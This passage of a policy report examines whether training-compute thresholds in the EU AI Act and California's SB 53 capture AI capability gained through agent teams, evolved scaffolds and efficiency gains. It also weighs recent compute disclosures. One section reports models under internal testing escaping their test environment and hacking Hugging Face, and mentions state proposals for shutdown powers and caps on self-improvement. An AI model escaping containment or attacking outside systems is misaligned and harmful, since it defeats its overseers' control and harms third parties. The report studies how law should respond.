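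These are single results, although very large ones, and they don't improve the underlying model, but they can make later searches easier. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of about 16 million lines that covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. People and agents can import the library into new proofs, so a weaker model that starts from such a library has less left to prove.

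### How little compute a team adds

Suppose 1,000 agents each generate 10 million tokens with the example model. Those 10^10 tokens take 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 0.02 per cent of the model's training compute. The table gives the results of the same calculation for the mathematics projects, assuming the example model had done the work. The token count for the simple groups is a rough guess that assumes Axiom's agents used as many tokens per line as Anthropic's did in September.

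| Project | Tokens generated | Compute with the example model | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents, 10 million tokens each | 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 0.02% |
| Fermat, 11 days | 6 × 10^9 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.013% |
| Fermat, 28.7 hours | 2 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
| Finite simple groups, 24 days | about 2 × 10^10 | about 4 × 10^21 | about 0.04% |

The models used may be much larger than the example model, but their size wouldn't change the shares, which depend only on how many tokens a model generates and how many it was trained on. For any model trained on 15 trillion tokens, generating 10 billion tokens takes 0.02 per cent of the training compute.

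The figures leave out the compute agents use to read. If each agent read 50 tokens for every one it wrote, and the system processed all of them afresh, the first row would rise to 10^23 FLOP, or 1.1 per cent. The true figure would usually be lower, because systems save and reuse much of the calculation for text they have already read.

Adding this compute to a model's total would rarely take it over a legal threshold. A team using 2 × 10^21 FLOP could push a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only if the model was already above 9.998 × 10^24. The example model, at 9 × 10^24, would need 500 such teams. The 30 per cent error that the Commission permits is more than a thousand times one team's contribution.

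Evolving a scaffold also takes little compute compared with training a model. At Heim and Koessler's price for training compute, the $22,000 for a Darwin Gödel Machine run would buy about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.35 per cent of the example model's total. Whichever of these searches legislators decided to count, almost no model would cross the threshold as a result.

### Whether the search needs a strong model

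A defender of thresholds can reply that the small share is misleading, because the team is useful only if its model is already unusually capable. A law that covers the model would then cover the source of the danger. Zhang and colleagues agree that the underlying model limits their system, and their Polyglot results support the point more directly. Evolution raised o3-mini's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, but replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original scaffold gave 32.0 per cent. The November Fermat run also suggests that a better model can make a specialised scaffold unnecessary, though the extra lemmas weaken that evidence.

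The SWE-bench results support critics of training-compute thresholds. Evolving the scaffold more than doubled the score, while replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer 3.7 in the original scaffold did not raise it.

Searches for a single solution seem to depend less on the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, and found that the choice made little difference to their results as long as the model had trained on enough code. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks and did well for its cost with open-weight models. In these problems, a program can score each short candidate automatically, so a weaker model can make up for worse candidates by generating more of them. A 13-million-line proof can also be checked automatically, but the agents writing it have to plan and coordinate for days.

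For the reply to hold, the capable models must also be above the threshold. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, which is a reason to doubt that capable models are above the threshold in the American state laws.

A transfer study could show how much the benefit of an evolved scaffold depends on the model. Researchers could use the five-model family from the inference experiment proposed earlier, trained with 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and evolve a scaffold separately with each model. They would then test every model with every evolved scaffold, the original scaffold and the best human-designed one. The tests would need new programming tasks and a quite different kind of task, such as attacking isolated computer systems. Every combination should get the same inference compute, which models using the original scaffold could use for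 repeated attempts. Three evolutionary runs per model, to reduce the effect of luck, would cost about $330,000 at the price of the SWE-bench run.

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with an evolved scaffold outperformed a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and run with the best human-designed scaffold, even on the unfamiliar tasks, a training-compute threshold would miss a general gain in capability. If the gain disappeared on those tasks, regulators could concentrate on scaffolds built for dangerous purposes. If small models gained little from any scaffold, the defenders' reply would hold.

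Researchers could run a simpler ablation on the Fermat project, removing one ingredient at a time. The November run changed the model, team size, coordination method and starting material all at once. Four runs, using the old and new models each with and without Prove2Me, would separate the effects of the model and Prove2Me if the number of agents and the lemmas stayed the same. A fifth run, using Prove2Me with a much smaller model, would test the reply directly.

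## Which models the thresholds caught and missed in 2025 and 2026

Leading AI companies usually keep the amount of compute they use for training secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders can rarely be sure which models have passed 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI. By June 2025, it had identified more than 30 models it believed were above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

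In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and stronger. OpenAI had shifted towards reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, and Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute again. A threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models take to train. Most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he accepted a competitive disadvantage in publishing this because he thought the issue had become too important to keep secret.

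Many of these models are probably still above the EU's threshold. McCandlish expects Anthropic's proposed 10^25 threshold to bring more Claude models under regulation, which can happen only if some of them fall between the two figures. He also thinks the change may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their compute totals.

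The statement doesn't name the models, give a total for any of them, or make clear how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on LessWrong, reports one clarification, that the figure includes post-training and RL. This rules out the simplest explanation for the low number, that Anthropic counted only pretraining. But Anthropic might still have left out the compute used to generate training data, including rejected samples. That compute can double a model's total when a verifier accepts only one token in a thousand (see the section on self-generated data).

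Another ambiguity is what counts as one training run. SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original run. If a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and later continues training it with another 4 × 10^25, each run is below the 10^26 threshold, but the model's total under SB 53 is 1.2 × 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI probably both continue pretraining their existing models.

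### Which Claude models may be above 10^26

Nesov reads McCandlish's statement as consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP to train its largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Claude Opus 5.5 too. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were probably trained with less than that.

He had previously guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 7.8 × 10^13 tokens in all. The usual formula gives 6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^26. After McCandlish's statement, he lowered the guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, for which the formula gives 7.3 × 10^25. The revision moved the Opus 4 models from above the state threshold to below it, which is a good reason not to rely on outside estimates to determine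 a model's legal status.

Estimates based on hardware also depend on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. According to Nesov, 8-bit arithmetic is usually 2 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on older chips and 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin. In the time a Rubin system takes to perform 8 × 10^25 operations at 16 bits, it could perform about 3.5 × 10^26 at 8 bits. Someone who knows how long the chips ran but not which format the developer used could therefore put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

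The table sets these figures beside some from earlier sections. Only the first two rest on information from the developer.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Where the figure comes from | Against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 for pretraining | Meta's figures, as Erben and colleagues report them | Above 10^25 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Below 10^26 | McCandlish | Below 10^26; not stated for 10^25 |
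| Claude Opus 4 series | About 7 × 10^25 | Nesov's revised guess | Above 10^25 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | About 3 × 10^26 | Nesov's working assumption | Above both |
| Grok 4 | About 10^26 after pretraining | Ord's estimate | Above 10^25; above 10^26 once pretraining is added |
| Leading models generally | About 10^27 | The figure used in Sacks's objection | Above both |

The last row is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement unless that row refers to a few very large models. EconoTimes gives the figure of 10^27 without naming any models. Some Claude models could well be that large, because McCandlish was speaking only of most of those already released. Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pretraining run, delayed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

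The gap between the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold and the frontier looks much smaller than the hundredfold gap Sacks suggested. If some models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. That would leave only a modest margin before further gains in efficiency brought such models under it.

backslashN draws a broader conclusion about international agreements. A proposal called Plan A would let developers publish better algorithms, on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less compute than its designers thought, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter adds that a pause couldn't last as long, because covert projects would be easier.

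Nesov replies that the result depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available after its pretraining are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. On those guesses, a limit of 10^26 would only just catch the new model, and another small improvement in efficiency would put it below the limit. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24, efficiency would have to improve another hundredfold before that happened.

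### Covered companies with uncovered models

Under SB 53, one large model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but it doesn't make the company's smaller models frontier models. If Nesov's guesses are right, Fable 5.0 makes Anthropic a frontier developer, and the company has to publish a transparency report when it releases Fable. The law doesn't require a report for an Opus model trained with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, however capable that model is.

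The threshold also limits incident reporting. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. If a model trained with less than 10^26 operations caused the incident, no deadline applies, even if the company also has a model above the threshold.

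In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered SB 53. The public learned of the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI disclosed it.

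McCandlish blames the compute threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident out. OpenAI has asked California to address a different gap by extending SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Lowering the compute threshold alone wouldn't achieve that.

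A third obstacle is the law's definition of an incident. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack didn't meet SB 53's "reporting threshold", which could refer to the severity of the harm. Harm from a catastrophic risk and some kinds of deception count as critical safety incidents under SB 53, but losing control of a frontier model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A hack that exposes confidential data might not qualify, even if the model took 10^27 FLOP to train.

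The incident therefore shows that SB 53's scope was too narrow, but it is weak evidence against the compute threshold in particular. Outsiders would need the two models' training-compute totals to know whether the threshold alone would have excluded the incident. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho's paper that the governor should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a cost test of $100 million, so if compute was the obstacle, SB 1047 would have had much the same problem.

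Legislators wanted the reports to serve as an early warning. The Legislature's findings in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) say that timely reporting helps the government respond if advanced and possibly dangerous capabilities emerge. The government would want to know that a model can escape a test environment and hack another company, even if nobody is injured. California eventually acted by other means. In November, its Attorney General sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

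### California's November review

On 18 November 2026, California released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency on how to update the state's AI safety laws. Governor Newsom convened four outside experts to advise on the report, and the agency also consulted the state's Office of Emergency Services. The review followed dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

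The report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would examine models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents and prepare ways to shut down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input.

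None of the recommendations in the governor's summary sets a new compute threshold, but two would make the old one less important. Testing during training would close the gap that OpenAI identified, and standards for all AI companies would apply to a developer whose models are all below 10^26. Legislators would still have to decide how much a five-person company must do, and might well return to compute or revenue to decide it.

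The power to cap self-improvement could cover some internal search that a compute total misses, such as agents that run experiments and train the next model on the results. But the definition is so narrow that a company whose staff approved each training run could argue that humans were still involved, even if AI had done almost all the work.

The recommendations would also bring back independent audits, which an earlier version of SB 53 required from 2030. The Assembly's analysis says that legislators dropped the audits to meet objections to the bill. The new proposals aren't law yet, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the Legislature from January to implement them. The Department of Technology's annual review of SB 53's definitions is a separate opportunity to change the 10^26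 figure.

### Better algorithms or search?

McCandlish says that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, not just more compute. If he is right, SB 53 could have missed capable Claude models even if search played no part. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate reported in the first section, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train with the methods of October 2023 would take about 5 × 10^24 in December 2026, which is below both thresholds.

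The remedy depends on the cause. If training gets more efficient at a steady rate, lawmakers can lower the threshold to match. Lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset about two and a half years of progress if efficiency doubles every nine months, or just over two years if it triples every year, as it would if Nesov's threefold gain recurred annually. A schedule of reductions would not work for search after release, because the amount of search depends on the user and the task.

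Even for efficiency, dividing the threshold by a single number is only an approximation. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements help more in larger training runs. In its invented example, a sparse design is 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A sparse model would need slightly more than a quarter of the compute to match a dense one trained with 10^25 FLOP, because its advantage is smaller in a smaller run. A regulator who divided the threshold by four would set it slightly too low.

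"Better algorithms" could mean a more efficient architecture or an RL method that lets a model learn more from each round of search. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence for search, since it attributes GPT-5's lower total compute to a shift towards post-training. So is o3's large lead over GPT-4o at almost the same pretraining loss. But much of the RL compute in both cases would count towards a legal total, so these comparisons are clearer evidence that the source of capability has changed than that a threshold missed it.

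Nesov also raises the possibility that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the pretrained version of Mythos 5, a much larger model. Opus 4.8's low compute total would then be partly due to the compute used for Mythos 5. The distillation clause that New York removed from its law was meant for such cases. If Nesov's guesses are right, Mythos 5 was above 10^26, and the clause would have covered Opus 4.8 as well.

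The public compute figures are even less informative about search by users. Even a complete list of training-compute totals for every model released in 2026 wouldn't show whether someone had used a small model to do something dangerous.

### Disclosures that would separate the causes

Companies could isolate gains in pretraining efficiency by publishing each model's pretraining compute and its loss on a common text. Kaplan notes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. If an older model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a newer one took 6 × 10^25, pretraining became 3.3 times as efficient. Companies would also have to say how much of the pretraining text other models wrote, and which ones, because otherwise distillation could look like a better algorithm.

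Companies could separate the effects of RL from those of inference scaling by running the before-and-after tests proposed earlier with both a small and a large token budget. The scaffold and tools would have to stay the same. These invented results show the number of tasks solved out of 100.

| | 10,000 tokens per task | 100,000 tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 20 | 22 |
| After RL | 50 | 65 |

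With the small inference budget, RL adds 30 tasks. The larger budget adds only 2 before RL but 15 afterwards, because RL has taught the model to use longer reasoning. Of the 45 tasks gained in total, 13 require both RL and the larger budget, so a law that counts the RL compute but not the extra tokens would count only part of what produced them.

If the company published only the last score, 65, and a training total below 10^26, its engineers could reasonably attribute the score to better algorithms and its critics to search. Publishing the other three scores would narrow the disagreement considerably. They are easy to produce if the company has kept a copy of the model from before RL.

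Companies would also have to disclose how much compute the RL took. If the 30-task gain took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that counted all that compute would have a fair chance of catching similar gains in future, but if it took 10^23 FLOP, no plausible compute threshold would.

Davidson also wants AI companies to publish data on algorithmic progress, but his aim is to learn whether better software alone could lead to an intelligence explosion. Measurements at several sizes of training run would help with both questions by showing whether a small developer could get the same compute savings as Anthropic. If the savings appear only in very large runs, lowering the threshold would mostly affect companies that already know how to train efficiently. If small runs benefit just as much, models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP could soon match some of those McCandlish described.
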